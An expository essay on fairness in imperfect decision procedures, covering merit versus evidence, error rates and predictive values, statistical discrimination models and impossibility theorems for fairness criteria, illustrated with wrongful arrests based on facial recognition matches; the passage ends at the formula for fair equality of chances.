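# True merit and observed evidence: the fairness of imperfect decision procedures

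## What is the difference between what a person deserves and what a procedure sees?

Courts, benefit offices and employers try to treat people according to some feature that justifies the treatment, such as innocence, need or ability. They cannot observe that feature directly, so they rely on evidence, which can mislead them. A court that follows every rule may still convict an innocent defendant if a witness mistakes her for the culprit and she spent the evening of the crime at home alone. Philosophers call such a procedure imperfect because the just outcome is defined independently of the procedure, which sometimes fails to reach it. The study of fairness in imperfect procedures draws on moral philosophy, law, economics and statistics, and much of it concerns how the mistakes are distributed. Even if any court will convict some innocent people, it matters whether innocent people of one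 race or sex run a larger risk than innocent people of another.

ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) relates the account that Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, gives in her lawsuit. Police in North Dakota were looking for a woman who had used a fake ID in thefts from several banks around Fargo. Facial recognition software returned a social media photo of Lipps as a possible match for the ID. Officers arrested her in July 2025, and she left custody on Christmas Eve, after she and her attorney produced bank records that placed her in Tennessee at the time of the thefts. No court convicted her, and part of her detention concerned alleged probation violations in an unrelated matter. The case still shows that what a person deserves can differ from what the available evidence suggests, because Lipps was innocent of the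 thefts throughout but the bank records were produced only after her arrest.

### Merit, evidence, outcome and group

Cangiotti and Loi (2022), in *Group Fairness Is Not Derivable From Justice*, use separate letters for what a person deserves and the evidence a procedure observes. Merit, or J, is whatever feature of a person justifies a better or worse outcome in the case at hand. For punishment, that is responsibility for the crime; for welfare, it may be need. Using the word "merit" does not imply a commitment to meritocracy. Philosophers disagree about what J should be, and someone who thinks that need alone should determine who gets what can define J as need and keep the rest of the framework.

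The outcome, U, is the benefit or burden that the procedure assigns. Evidence, X, is everything about the person and the case that the procedure responds to, so it is much broader than legal evidence. It includes testimony and documents, but also the defendant's tone of voice, the color of a witness's skin and the temperature of the courtroom if these affect the verdict, even unintentionally.

To keep the mathematics simple, Cangiotti and Loi give each letter two values and use 1 for the side that favors the defendant:

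- J = 1 if the defendant is really innocent, and J = 0 if she is really guilty.
- X = 1 if the facts that suffice for acquittal are in place, and X = 0 if they are not.
- U = 1 if the court acquits her, and U = 0 if it convicts.

They assume that the procedure is deterministic, meaning that the same full set of inputs always produces the same verdict. Then X = 1 if and only if U = 1. Merit does not appear in that formula. Take two defendants with X = 0, one guilty and one innocent. The probability of conviction is the same for both:

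P(U = 0 | J = 0, X = 0) = P(U = 0 | J = 1, X = 0) = 1.

Guilt tends to influence the evidence, because people who commit crimes often leave traces, and a sensible procedure relies on this. But J can affect the verdict only through X, so once X is fixed, whether the defendant is actually innocent makes no further difference to the verdict.

Cangiotti and Loi give the deliberately silly example of a court that takes one written description of the case from the defense and one from the prosecution, counts the characters in both, and convicts if and only if the total is a prime number. Once the descriptions are written, the facts that determine the verdict exist, even if nobody has done the arithmetic. Those facts have nothing to do with who committed the crime. A real trial is far better because its X follows J reasonably well, but X determines U in the same way.

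J determines whether the outcome was right. Convicting is right if J = 0 and wrong if J = 1, regardless of the evidence. Errors therefore occur when J and X disagree, either because an innocent person appears guilty (J = 1, X = 0) or because the evidence against a guilty person falls short (J = 0, X = 1).

Reforming a procedure changes which facts are enough for a given outcome, but it doesn't change anyone's merit. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) describes a ruling by a federal judge in Kentucky that makes this kind of change for arrests. Alain Vizcay Osorio was jailed on suspicion of check fraud, and he accuses a detective of relying only on a facial recognition match. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he was not at the bank when someone presented the check. The judge let the suit proceed and held that the Constitution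 forbids arresting someone on an uncorroborated AI match. Where police follow that rule, some innocent people who resemble a suspect will stay free, and presumably some guilty people will too. Cangiotti and Loi similarly note that a change to trials that raises an innocent defendant's chance of acquittal may also raise a guilty defendant's.

The remaining letter, G, stands for group, a socially important category, such as race or sex, that does not itself justify a different outcome. Being a woman is no ground for acquittal, so sex is a G in a criminal trial. Cangiotti and Loi define groups much more broadly, counting every feature other than merit as morally arbitrary and allowing a group to have a single member.

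### Perfect, imperfect and pure procedures

All of this assumes a standard for the right outcome that is independent of the procedure. Some procedures have no such standard. The political philosopher Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, classifies procedures by whether such a standard exists and, if so, whether any workable method is sure to meet it.

Rawls's example of perfect procedural justice is dividing a cake, assuming that the fair division is an equal one. One person cuts the cake and takes the last piece. If she wants as much as she can get and has a steady hand, she will cut equal slices, since any larger slice would go to somebody else. The standard of fairness is set before the procedure begins, and the procedure guarantees that it is met. Rawls doubts that many such procedures, or perhaps any, exist for questions of practical importance. In the notation above, a perfect criminal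 court would have P(U = 0 | J = 0) = 1 and P(U = 0 | J = 1) = 0, meaning that it would convict every guilty defendant and no innocent one.

Rawls's example of imperfect procedural justice is an actual criminal trial. The independent standard is that the court should convict the defendant if and only if she committed the offense, but no feasible set of rules always achieves this. Rawls says that judge and jury may do everything properly and still convict an innocent man, in which case the injustice "springs from no human fault but from a fortuitous combination of circumstances". So in judging a court, whether the defendant got what she deserved is a separate question from whether everyone followed the rules.

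Gambling illustrates pure procedural justice. If people make a series of voluntary bets at fair odds and nobody cheats, the distribution of cash at the end is fair, whatever it is. Nobody could have named the right distribution beforehand, so the players have to actually play. Almost any distribution of money could have resulted from some series of fair bets, but Rawls points out that this possibility doesn't make it fair.

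Studying error rates makes sense only for imperfect procedures. A perfect procedure makes no errors, and a pure procedure has no separate standard by which its outcomes could be wrong.

### Two ways of counting the same mistakes

Statisticians call a rule that sorts cases into categories a classifier. A court that convicts or acquits is a classifier, whether or not it uses a computer. The table below uses figures from a worked example by Cangiotti and Loi, who also compare male and female defendants. Of 10,000 defendants, 2,500 are guilty and 7,500 are innocent. The court convicts three quarters of the guilty and a tenth of the innocent.

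| | Guilty | Innocent | All defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court convicts | 1,875 | 750 | 2,625 |
| Court acquits | 625 | 6,750 | 7,375 |
| Total | 2,500 | 7,500 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of the group that truly has the property at issue. Here that property is guilt, and 2,500 of the 10,000 people are guilty, so the base rate is 25 percent. A "positive" is anyone the procedure classifies as having the property, so a false positive is an innocent person the court convicts, and a false negative is a guilty person it acquits.

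Both error rates come from reading down a column. The false positive rate is the share of people truly lacking the property whom the procedure nonetheless says have it: 750 out of 7,500, or 10 percent. The false negative rate is the share of people truly having it whom the procedure says lack it: 625 out of 2,500, or 25 percent. (That this equals the base rate is an accident of the numbers.)

Each row gives a predictive value, which is the share of people with that classification who were classified correctly. For convictions this is 1,875 out of 2,625, about 71 percent, and for acquittals it is 6,750 out of 7,375, about 92 percent.

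The court convicts one innocent person in ten, and 29 percent of the people it convicts are innocent. Both figures describe the same 750 people, but the first is a share of the innocent and the second is a share of the convicted. A defendant who knows that she is innocent, and knows nothing else that sets her case apart, should put her risk of conviction at 10 percent. Someone who wants to know what share of the prison's inmates were wrongly convicted needs the 29 percent figure.

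The base rate connects them. The share of innocent people among the convicts is

(0.10 × 0.75) / (0.10 × 0.75 + 0.75 × 0.25) = 0.075 / 0.2625 ≈ 0.29,

where the numerator is the false positive rate times the innocent share of defendants, and the second term in the denominator is the conviction rate for the guilty times the guilty share. Now suppose that prosecutors start to bring much weaker cases, so that only 500 of the 10,000 defendants are guilty, while the court goes on convicting three quarters of the guilty and a tenth of the innocent. It will convict 375 guilty people and 950 innocent ones. About 72 percent of its convicts are now innocent, and its false positive rate is still 10 percent. The court treats an innocent defendant no worse than before. It simply has more of them in front of it.

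Even specialists mix these quantities up. *Algorithmic Fairness*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines the false positive rate as the number of people wrongly predicted to have a trait, divided by the number predicted to have it. With the figures above, this would give 29 percent, the share of convictions that are mistaken. The standard definition divides by the number of people who lack the trait. The entry's own discussion of reoffending scores requires the standard definition, because the complaint it describes concerns people who did not reoffend.

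Judging a court by one error rate alone is also unwise. A court that acquits everybody has a false positive rate of zero and a false negative rate of 100 percent, and one that convicts everybody has the reverse. Cangiotti and Loi call these procedures degenerate. For a procedure to count as reasonable, they require only that it be more likely to convict a guilty defendant than an innocent one. The court in the table meets this standard, convicting 75 percent of guilty defendants and 10 percent of innocent ones, but it still imprisons 750 innocent people.

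### Is there a fact about merit?

A real court could fill in only the last column of that table. It knows that it convicted 2,625 people and acquitted 7,375, but it has no separate list of who was guilty. The other columns assume that a person may objectively deserve acquittal even if no feasible procedure could establish that she does. Cangiotti and Loi describe this assumption as their basic philosophical postulate. They distinguish what a person deserves, which is a moral fact, from what computer scientists usually call the ground truth, which is something somebody recorded, such as an arrest.

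Not everyone accepts the postulate for trials. The legal scholar Morss, in *Crime Stories* (2004), argues that Rawls misclassified the criminal trial and that it belongs with fair betting. On this view, a verdict cannot be assessed from outside the trial, so it is correct if the procedure was. Morss draws on Jürgen Habermas, who ties the legitimacy of law to democratic procedure, and on the pragmatism of the American judge Richard Posner, who holds that judges should aim at reasonable decisions rather than truth in the philosophers' sense. If this is right, the 750 convictions are not errors, and a court's false positive rate is meaningless rather than just unknown.

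This position has some merit. A legal system needs verdicts that stand, and a convict cannot undo one merely by insisting that it is false. But the position looks hard to hold consistently, because Morss accepts that journalists and members of the public may properly look for other kinds of truth about the events behind a case. If there is a truth for a journalist to find, then there is a fact about what the defendant did, and we can meaningfully ask how often verdicts agree with it.

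The remaining question is whether disagreement makes a verdict unjust, and the nature of punishment seems to favor Rawls's answer. A court punishes a person for having done something, so if she did not do it, the punishment has no basis, even if everyone involved behaved well. In *The Globalization of What?*, Poama (2012) makes a related objection, arguing that purely procedural theories of global criminal justice cannot account for what is distinctive about punishing people.

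The postulate is easier to accept for some decisions than for others. Guilt is a fact about the past. Need and ability are facts about the present, but they come in degrees. The framework allows for this, because Cangiotti and Loi let J take many values or combine several features, and use two values only for simplicity. The postulate is harder to accept for predictions. A defendant either committed last year's burglary or did not, so a verdict is correct or incorrect. But suppose a score puts her among people of whom seven in ten will reoffend. As *Algorithmic Fairness* points out, the score may be accurate, in that seven in ten of them do, even if she never offends again. When the judge sets bail, there may not yet be any fact about her future conduct to get right or wrong, and that conduct will depend partly on whether the judge releases her.

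## How do equally deserving people end up with different outcomes?

A procedure can treat two equally deserving people differently only if it has different evidence about them. Sometimes one of them was just unlucky. In other cases the evidence is less precise for members of one group, or makes them look worse than they are. Direct discrimination can also produce different outcomes, as can disadvantages that accumulate when one biased decision feeds into the next, but neither is necessary. Economists have known since the 1970s that an employer who cares only about ability and draws the right conclusions from the evidence may still give equally able people from two groups very different chances.

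### Test scores with random error

*The Statistical Theory of Racism and Sexism* (Phelps, 1972) compares an employer to a traveler in a strange town who must choose between eating dinner at the hotel and eating elsewhere. If it takes too much time or money to find out about the restaurants, and the traveler believes the hotel is the worse choice at least half the time, then always eating out is a sensible rule, even though the hotel would serve the better meal on some nights. An employer who cannot cheaply learn much about each applicant may use race or sex in the same way.

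Phelps turned this idea into a small statistical model, which Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, restated and criticized. The employer wants to know an applicant's merit, J, which here is her ability to do the job. What the employer sees is a test score, S, equal to merit plus an error:

S = J + e.

The error averages zero, follows a bell curve (the normal distribution) and is unrelated to J. Merit follows a bell curve too, centered on the mean of the applicant's group, a. The best estimate of her merit, M, is then a weighted average of the group mean and her score:

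M = (1 − w) × a + w × S, where w = Var(J) / (Var(J) + Var(e)).

Var stands for variance, the square of the standard deviation. The weight w is the reliability of the test. It is close to 1 when errors are small, which puts the employer's estimate near the score, and close to 0 when errors are large, which keeps the estimate near the group mean. The employer adjusts a very high score down because outstanding people are rarer than merely good ones, so someone with such a score has probably had some luck as well.

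Suppose that merit has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, and that an applicant passes if her estimate is at least 120. An employer who could see merit directly would pass a person of merit 130 and fail a person of merit 110. Now let the test have errors with a standard deviation of 5. Then

w = 225 / (225 + 25) = 0.9, so M = 10 + 0.9 × S.

An applicant needs a score of at least 110 / 0.9, or about 122.2, for her estimate to reach 120. An applicant of merit 130 reaches that score unless her error is below −7.8, or 1.56 standard deviations below zero, so she passes about 94 percent of the time. An applicant of merit 110 needs an error of at least +12.2, or 2.44 standard deviations above zero, so she passes about 0.7 percent of the time.

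Even with this rather good test, about six of every hundred people of merit 130 fail, though they are as able as the 94 who pass. Aigner and Cain regard such differences within a group as inevitable because no real test predicts ability exactly, but they expect the differences to narrow as employers watch people work. Random error does not by itself favor one group over another. If the test is equally precise for two groups with the same mean, a person of merit 130 has the same 6 percent chance of failing in either group.

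### Noisier evidence about one group

Take a second group with exactly the same distribution of merit, but let the errors in its members' scores have a standard deviation of 15. Now

w = 225 / (225 + 225) = 0.5, so M = 50 + 0.5 × S,

and an applicant needs a score of 140 to pass. A person of merit 130 must have an error of at least +10, or 0.67 standard deviations, and her chance drops to about 25 percent. A person of merit 110 needs +30, which is two standard deviations, and her chance rises to about 2.3 percent.

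The employer has used the same formula and pass mark for both groups, and the groups are equally able. Aigner and Cain's expression for the average estimate of people with a given merit explains the result. It is (1 − w) × a + w × J, where a is the group's average merit, J is the person's own merit and w is the weight given to the test score. For merit 130 it comes to 127 with the precise test and 115 with the noisy one. The pass mark lies between these figures, so a candidate with merit 130 usually passes if she takes the precise test and usually fails if she takes the noisy one.

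These estimates are all calibrated, meaning that people with the same estimate have, on average, exactly the merit estimated. Among people with an estimate of 120, merit averages 120 in both the noisy group and the precise group. An auditor who checked the estimates one value at a time would find nothing to correct, even though a person of merit 130 passes nearly four times as often in one group as in the other.

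Noise can raise a group's overall pass rate. If the pass mark is 90, 83 percent of the group pass with the noisy test and 76 percent with the precise one, because noise pulls estimates toward 100, which raises the estimates of people with low merit. A person of merit 80, who ought to fail, passes about 4 percent of the time with the precise test and 50 percent with the noisy one. A deserving person of merit 100 still does somewhat worse with the noisy test, passing 91 percent of the time instead of 99. Noisy evidence therefore harms deserving people most when the pass mark is high, as it is for selective jobs and colleges.

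Aigner and Cain doubted that this explains much of the actual pay gap between groups. If employers simply pay each worker her estimated merit, noise doesn't change a group's average pay, because the estimates average out to the group mean. Employers' dislike of risk could create a gap in averages. At an estimate of 120, true merit has a standard deviation of about 4.7 in the precise group and 10.6 in the noisy one, so a cautious employer might pay less to a worker from the noisy group. But Aigner and Cain thought the wage gaps of their time, perhaps 10 to 30 percent for workers with equal schooling, were too large for risk aversion to explain, particularly since big firms can spread their risks and the least cautious employers would bid up the wages of underpaid workers.

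The other possibility is a cutoff, as in the worked example. Aigner and Cain describe an extreme version in which a test measures white workers' ability perfectly but gives no information about Black workers' ability, while a minimum wage stops firms from hiring anyone of below-average ability. Once firms allow for the costs of hiring and of mistakes, they hire half of the white workers and none of the equally able Black workers.

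There is some evidence that real tests are less precise for some groups. Aigner and Cain cite a review in which the Scholastic Aptitude Test, used in American college admissions, predicted college grades less reliably for Black students than for white students. This counted against Phelps's main version of the model, in which Black applicants' scores were more informative, although he also allowed for the opposite case. In consumer lending, *How Costly is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021) found that lenders face more uncertainty about the default risk of historically under-served groups. According to Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, Blattner and Nelson used anonymized credit data on 50 million people and a marketing dataset that identified borrowers by income, race and ethnicity. Since rejected applicants have no mortgage to default on, the study looked at how these applicants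 had kept up with other debts, such as car loans. The result is therefore partly an inference, but car loans are a reasonable guide because people who fall behind on them tend to be those who would fall behind on a mortgage.

*Differential Validity in Fair Lending* (Caro, Gillis and Nelson, 2025) uses "differential validity" to mean that predictions of creditworthiness are less accurate for some groups than for others. It criticizes American enforcement of fair lending law for looking almost entirely at approval rates and interest rates. A lender that is worse at identifying creditworthy people in one group could approve equal shares of two groups and still turn away many more creditworthy people in that group.

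### Estimates pulled toward a group's average

So far both groups have had the same average merit. Consider a third group with a mean of 90 and the same noisy test. The estimate becomes

M = 45 + 0.5 × S,

and an applicant needs a score of 150. A person of merit 130 must have an error of at least +20, or 1.33 standard deviations, and she passes about 9 percent of the time. The table puts the three cases side by side.

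| Group mean | Standard deviation of error | Score needed to pass | Average estimate at merit 130 | Merit 130 passes | Merit 110 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 122.2 | 127 | 94% | 0.7% |
| 100 | 15 | 140 | 115 | 25% | 2.3% |
| 90 | 15 | 150 | 110 | 9% | 0.4% |

The estimates for the group with the lower mean are also calibrated. At every level of merit, its members' estimates average 5 points lower than those of equally able people who take the same noisy test in a group with a mean of 100. In general, this gap is (1 − w) times the difference between the group means, so it is largest where the evidence about individuals is weakest. With the precise test, it would be 1 point.

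Aigner and Cain concede that in this case the employer pays a Black worker less than an equally able white worker, at every level of ability. They do not call this economic discrimination by the employer, because each group's average pay matches its average productivity. In their view, equal pay for equal scores would discriminate against white workers, who are on average more productive here than Black workers with the same score. They place the injustice earlier, in schooling and whatever else lowered Black workers' average productivity. This position is coherent for groups, but it is less convincing as an answer to the individual of merit 130, who has already overcome those disadvantages and whom the employer marks down because others in the group have not.

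The argument also requires the employer to be right about the group means. Phelps allowed that an employer's beliefs might come from past experience with the two groups or just from prevailing opinion. Aigner and Cain reply that an employer who persistently underrates a group will lose out to competitors who do not. Even if that is true in labor markets, it hardly applies to courts and benefit offices, which have no competitors. A low opinion of a group can also be correct because people act on it. In models that go back to the economist Kenneth Arrow, workers decide whether to acquire a skill, and those who expect no employer to hire people like them have no reason to acquire it. Employers then find few skilled workers in the group, as they expected.

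Phelps did not think a statistical explanation excused discrimination. "Discrimination is no less damaging to its victims for being statistical," he wrote, and he thought it no less important for social policy to counter.

### Evidence shifted against a group

Noise raises some scores and lowers others. A test can also understate the merit of everyone in a group by a similar amount, for instance if its questions assume experiences that are rare in the group. Suppose the precise test takes 10 points off every member of a group whose mean merit is 100, and the employer does not know about the deduction. A person of merit 130 now needs an error of at least +2.2 to pass, so her chance of passing falls from 94 percent to about 33 percent.

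Aigner and Cain treat a constant shift in a group's test scores as harmless, since the employer can add the missing points back and recover the estimates that a fair test would have given. They see unreliability as the deeper problem because no such correction exists for it. This is mathematically right, but the employer has to know the size of the shift and who belongs to the group, and be free to use that knowledge. Phelps mentions that the law of his day barred employers from asking about race on written applications, and that the Boston Symphony Orchestra auditioned players behind an opaque screen. A screen keeps out the listener's prejudices, but it also prevents any correction by group, which does not matter for judging the sound of a violin but would matter for a shifted test.

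Unlike noise, an uncorrected shift leaves the estimates badly calibrated. People in the affected group with an estimate of 120 have an average merit of 129, and an employer who later learned their true merit would notice the error. But if the records of later performance are shifted in the same way, comparing the estimates with those records won't reveal it.

### Evidence a person cannot supply

Some people have hardly any evidence to offer. In the model, an applicant without a score gets an estimate equal to her group's mean, whatever her merit. Caro and colleagues note that credit reports contain less data on historically disadvantaged groups, often because those groups inherited a lack of access to credit, and people who could not borrow have no record of repaying. They also quote a warning in a 1996 *Federal Reserve Bulletin* article that scoring models frequently left out rent and utility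 payments. A tenant who has paid her rent on time for ten years has shown the trait a lender cares about, but such a model does not count those payments.

The philosopher David Gray Grant calls a closely related problem evidentiary unfairness. As *Algorithmic Fairness* explains the idea, disadvantaged people often have fewer of the features that predict good outcomes. Living in a poor neighborhood, for example, predicts both reoffending and failure to repay loans. A poor person who would stay out of trouble and repay her loans has difficulty showing that she differs from her neighbors. An able applicant from an unknown college faces a similar difficulty when employers look for prestigious colleges.

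Everything in such a person's file may be true. She does live in that neighborhood, and people who live there may really default more often. Her address therefore works like group membership in the model and pulls her estimate toward the average of the people around her, even if the lender never learns her race. The people most exposed to this are those whose circumstances already count against them, which is why Grant treats it as a matter of fairness as well as accuracy.

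The objection that procedures should judge people on their own characteristics, not those of a group, is hard to make precise, as Aigner and Cain point out. A test score seems to belong to the individual, but an employer can learn something from it only because of how other people with that score have performed. Banning all inferences of this kind would rule out almost all evidence. A more workable objection is that a person had no realistic way to add the evidence that would have set her apart. Angela Lipps at least had bank records that placed her far from the Fargo thefts. Someone just as innocent who paid for everything in cash might have had nothing to show.

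How much evidence a person can supply depends partly on the procedure. If the employer in the worked example gave everyone in the noisy group a second test and averaged the two scores, the variance of the error would halve, provided the two tests' errors were independent. The weight w would rise to two thirds, the average score needed would drop from 140 to 130, and a person of merit 130 would pass half the time instead of a quarter of the time. If the second test repeated the first test's error for each person, averaging the scores would not help.

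### When unequal information makes unequal outcomes unavoidable

Several theorems show how far these differences follow from unequal information alone. Patty and Penn give an example in *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination*. Half of the male and half of the female job applicants are qualified, and half of each sex pass a test. Among those who pass, 80 percent of the men are qualified but only 60 percent of the women. The employer gains 1 by hiring a qualified person and loses 2 by hiring an unqualified one, so hiring is worthwhile only if the applicant is at least two-thirds likely to be qualified. The employer therefore hires every man who passes and no women. As a result, a qualified man has an 80 percent chance of getting the job, while a qualified woman has no chance.

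Before the test, the employer puts each applicant's chance of being qualified at 50 percent. Afterward, the estimate is either 20 or 80 percent for a man, and either 40 or 60 percent for a woman. The average is 50 percent in both cases, but the men's estimates are further apart. Statisticians call the men's distribution a mean-preserving spread of the women's. A test that produces such a spread is more informative because it moves the employer's estimates further from 50 percent.

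Escudé, Onuchic and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Discrimination and Statistical Informativeness*, show that a theorem that David Blackwell published in the early 1950s settles when one group must lose out. They assume two groups with the same distribution of skills. Each firm has a list of tasks, sees some signal about each worker, forms correct beliefs from it, assigns her to the task where she is worth most and pays her what it expects her to produce. Under these assumptions:

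- Every firm pays one group no more on average than the other, and some possible firm pays it strictly less, exactly when the signals about that group are less informative in the sense just described.
- If neither group's signals are more informative than the other's, some firms pay the first group less and other firms pay the second group less.
- The two groups earn the same on average at every possible firm only if the firms' beliefs about them have exactly the same distribution.

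The result extends to interviews. If firms have to pay to learn about applicants, some will interview only the more informative group, and no firm will do the reverse. With Patty and Penn's numbers, testing a man is worth 0.2 to the employer on average and testing a woman is worth nothing, so an employer would test only men if a test had any cost below 0.2.

*A Characterization of "Phelpsian" Statistical Discrimination* (Chambers and Echenique, 2018) had already shown that information about one group only has to be different, not worse, to cause a gap. In its example, workers have one of three skills, each equally common in groups A and B. The firm has two tasks. In the first, a worker with skill 1 produces 1 and the others produce nothing. In the second, workers with skills 1, 2 and 3 produce 0, 1/2 and 3. In group A, the firm can recognize skill 1 but cannot tell skills 2 and 3 apart. In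 group B, it can recognize skill 3 but cannot tell skills 1 and 2 apart. Workers are then paid as follows.

| | Skill 1 | Skill 2 | Skill 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1 | 7/4 | 7/4 | 3/2 |
| Group B | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 | 4/3 |

Workers with the same skill earn different amounts in every column. Group A earns more on average, but a firm that reversed the roles of skills 1 and 3 would pay group B more. Chambers and Echenique prove that such gaps are impossible only when each distribution of skills can arise from just one distribution of signals. Escudé and colleagues conclude pessimistically that this condition prevents discrimination only by ensuring that groups with the same skills never differ in their signals.

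These theorems concern every firm that could exist, so a gap at some possible firm may not appear at any actual one. A firm with a single task, the case Aigner and Cain had in mind, pays both groups the same on average. The theorems also compare group averages. When the groups have the same skills, a gap in average pay implies that some equally skilled people are paid differently, but equal averages do not imply that equally skilled people are paid the same. In these theorems, a worker is paid what she is worth to the firm, so she gains when the firm can use its information well. A defendant's interest in acquittal is not tied to the court's aims in this way. Poor evidence about a group might even protect its members in a court that convicts only when it is nearly certain.

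Patty and Penn have another result that carries over to courts more easily because it deals directly with people's chances. A test gives a clear pass, which only qualified people get, a clear fail, which only unqualified people get, or an unclear result. Let c be the probability of a clear result, and suppose the employer hires everyone with a clear pass, nobody with a clear fail and a share d of the rest. Then a qualified applicant's chance of the job is c + d(1 − c) and an unqualified applicant's is d(1 − c), so the difference is always c. If c is 0.8 for men and 0.5 for women, the difference is 80 percentage points for men and 50 for women, whatever d the employer picks for each sex. The employer can therefore give qualified men and women equal chances, or unqualified men and women equal chances, but not both. If c is the same for both sexes, any rule that ignores sex equalizes both pairs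 of chances, even when more women than men are qualified.

This impossibility holds only if the employer acts on every clear result. An employer could equalize everything by treating some of the men's clear results as unclear, but would not hire any additional qualified women by doing so.

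## Should fairness compare people with equal merit or people with equal scores?

The employer with a precise test for one group and a noisy test for another had calibrated estimates for both, but equally able people still had very different chances of passing. Whether the employer treated the groups equally depends on which people one compares, and statisticians have a criterion for each comparison:

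- **Separation** holds if people with the same true label have the same chances of each decision, whatever their group. The comparison fixes merit and looks at what happens to people.
- **Sufficiency** holds if people who receive the same decision or score are equally likely to have the property in question, whatever their group. The comparison fixes the decision and looks at merit.

Y is the true label, D is the decision, and G is the group. Separation means that P(D | Y, G) does not vary with G, and sufficiency means that P(Y | D, G) does not vary with G. We assume for now that the true label records merit correctly, so that Y is actual guilt and not just an arrest.

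### Equal error rates, unequal predictive values

Cangiotti and Loi divide the 10,000 defendants in their example into 6,000 men, of whom 2,000 are guilty, and 4,000 women, of whom 500 are guilty. As before, the court convicts three quarters of the guilty and a tenth of the innocent, among both men and women.

| | Guilty men | Innocent men | Guilty women | Innocent women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court convicts | 1,500 | 400 | 375 | 350 |
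| Court acquits | 500 | 3,600 | 125 | 3,150 |
| Total | 2,000 | 4,000 | 500 | 3,500 |

Separation holds exactly, but sufficiency fails. Of the 1,900 convicted men, 79 percent are guilty, compared with only 52 percent of the 725 convicted women. Acquittals are more often correct for women, as 96 percent of acquitted women are innocent, compared with 88 percent of acquitted men.

The gap comes from the base rates, since a third of the male defendants are guilty but only an eighth of the female defendants. Cangiotti and Loi call the result a greater injustice for women. That is true of the convicted women as a group, nearly half of whom are innocent, but not of an innocent woman before her trial, who has the same 10 percent risk of conviction as an innocent man.

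Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2023) give the reverse case in *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions*, adapting it from the philosopher Robert Long. A fallible grader marks 303 papers by Buddhist students and 303 by Muslim students. Each paper truly deserves either an A or a B.

| | Deserved an A | Deserved a B | Correct grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buddhist students graded A | 2 | 1 | 2 in 3 |
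| Buddhist students graded B | 100 | 200 | 2 in 3 |
| Muslim students graded A | 200 | 100 | 2 in 3 |
| Muslim students graded B | 1 | 2 | 2 in 3 |

Each grade is equally reliable for both groups, so sufficiency holds. But among students who wrote A papers, 200 of 201 Muslims received an A, compared with 2 of 102 Buddhists. Even a Muslim student who wrote a B paper had a 98 percent chance of receiving an A.

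Loi and colleagues call this grader a significant improvement on an uninformed guess, but nearly all of the improvement comes from religion. Giving every Muslim an A and every Buddhist a B, without reading any papers, would get 402 of the 606 grades right, and the grader gets 404 right. A grader can therefore satisfy sufficiency while hardly distinguishing good papers from bad ones within either group.

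### Why both criteria can rarely hold at once

Let p be a group's base rate, FPR its false positive rate, TPR its true positive rate (the share of guilty people whom the court convicts) and PPV the predictive value of a conviction. In a group of N defendants, the court convicts TPR × p × N guilty people and FPR × (1 − p) × N innocent ones. The ratio of wrong to right convictions is therefore

(1 − PPV) / PPV = [FPR × (1 − p)] / [TPR × p],

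and rearranging it gives an identity that Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, uses to show the conflict:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR.

For the men in the table, the three factors are 1/2, 400/1,500 and 3/4, and their product is 0.10. For the women, the factors are 1/7, 350/375 and 3/4, and their product is also 0.10.

Suppose the court wants convictions to be as reliable for women as for men, while still convicting 75 percent of guilty women. By the identity, the false positive rate for women must then be 1/7 × 4/15 × 3/4, or about 2.9 percent. The court may convict only 100 innocent women instead of 350, and an innocent man is three and a half times as likely to be convicted as an innocent woman. In general, if two groups have the same PPV and the same TPR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ.

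With unequal base rates, only a court that makes no mistakes of either kind can satisfy both criteria. If a court never convicts an innocent person, FPR is 0 and PPV is 1 in both groups, whatever the base rates, but sufficiency also covers acquittals. If that court convicts 75 percent of the guilty, 11 percent of the men it acquits are guilty, compared with 3 percent of the women.

Chouldechova wrote during a dispute over COMPAS, a score used in American courts to predict reoffending. Its critics cited unequal error rates, while its developer cited equal predictive values. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores anywhere between 0 and 1. They impose three conditions. Scores must be calibrated within each group, the average score of innocent people must be the same in both groups, and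 so must the average score of guilty people.

The proof is short. If ten people have a calibrated score of 0.3, three of them are guilty on average, so the scores in a group add up to the number of guilty people in it. Let x be the average score of the innocent and y the average score of the guilty. Then

(1 − p) × x + p × y = p, so x = [p / (1 − p)] × (1 − y).

With the base rates in the table, x must equal (1 − y)/2 for men and (1 − y)/7 for women. If x and y are the same for both sexes, the only solution is y = 1 and x = 0, so every guilty person scores 1 and every innocent person scores 0. The proof does not depend on where the scores come from, so it applies to a judge's private estimates as well as a computer's. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal.

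Later work has removed most of the remaining restrictions. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, prove that when base rates differ, only a perfect score satisfies both separation and sufficiency, even if the scores are not probabilities and only mean the same thing in both groups. They also note that researchers studying educational and employment tests found such conflicts between definitions of fairness in the 1960s and 1970s. Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*, extend the conflict to decisions with more than two outcomes, such as credit tiers. They point out that the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias but does not specify how to measure it.

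Equal base rates make it possible to satisfy both criteria, but they don't guarantee it, as the employer's two equally able groups show.

### Fair equality of chances

The theorems show that one criterion usually has to give way, but not which one. Loi and colleagues propose to decide by looking at what the procedure distributes and what would justify giving some people more of it than others. Their principle, fair equality of chances, is that equally deserving people should have the same expected outcome whatever their group. In symbols, for any two groups g and g′ and any level of merit j,

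E(U | g, j) = E(U | g′, j).

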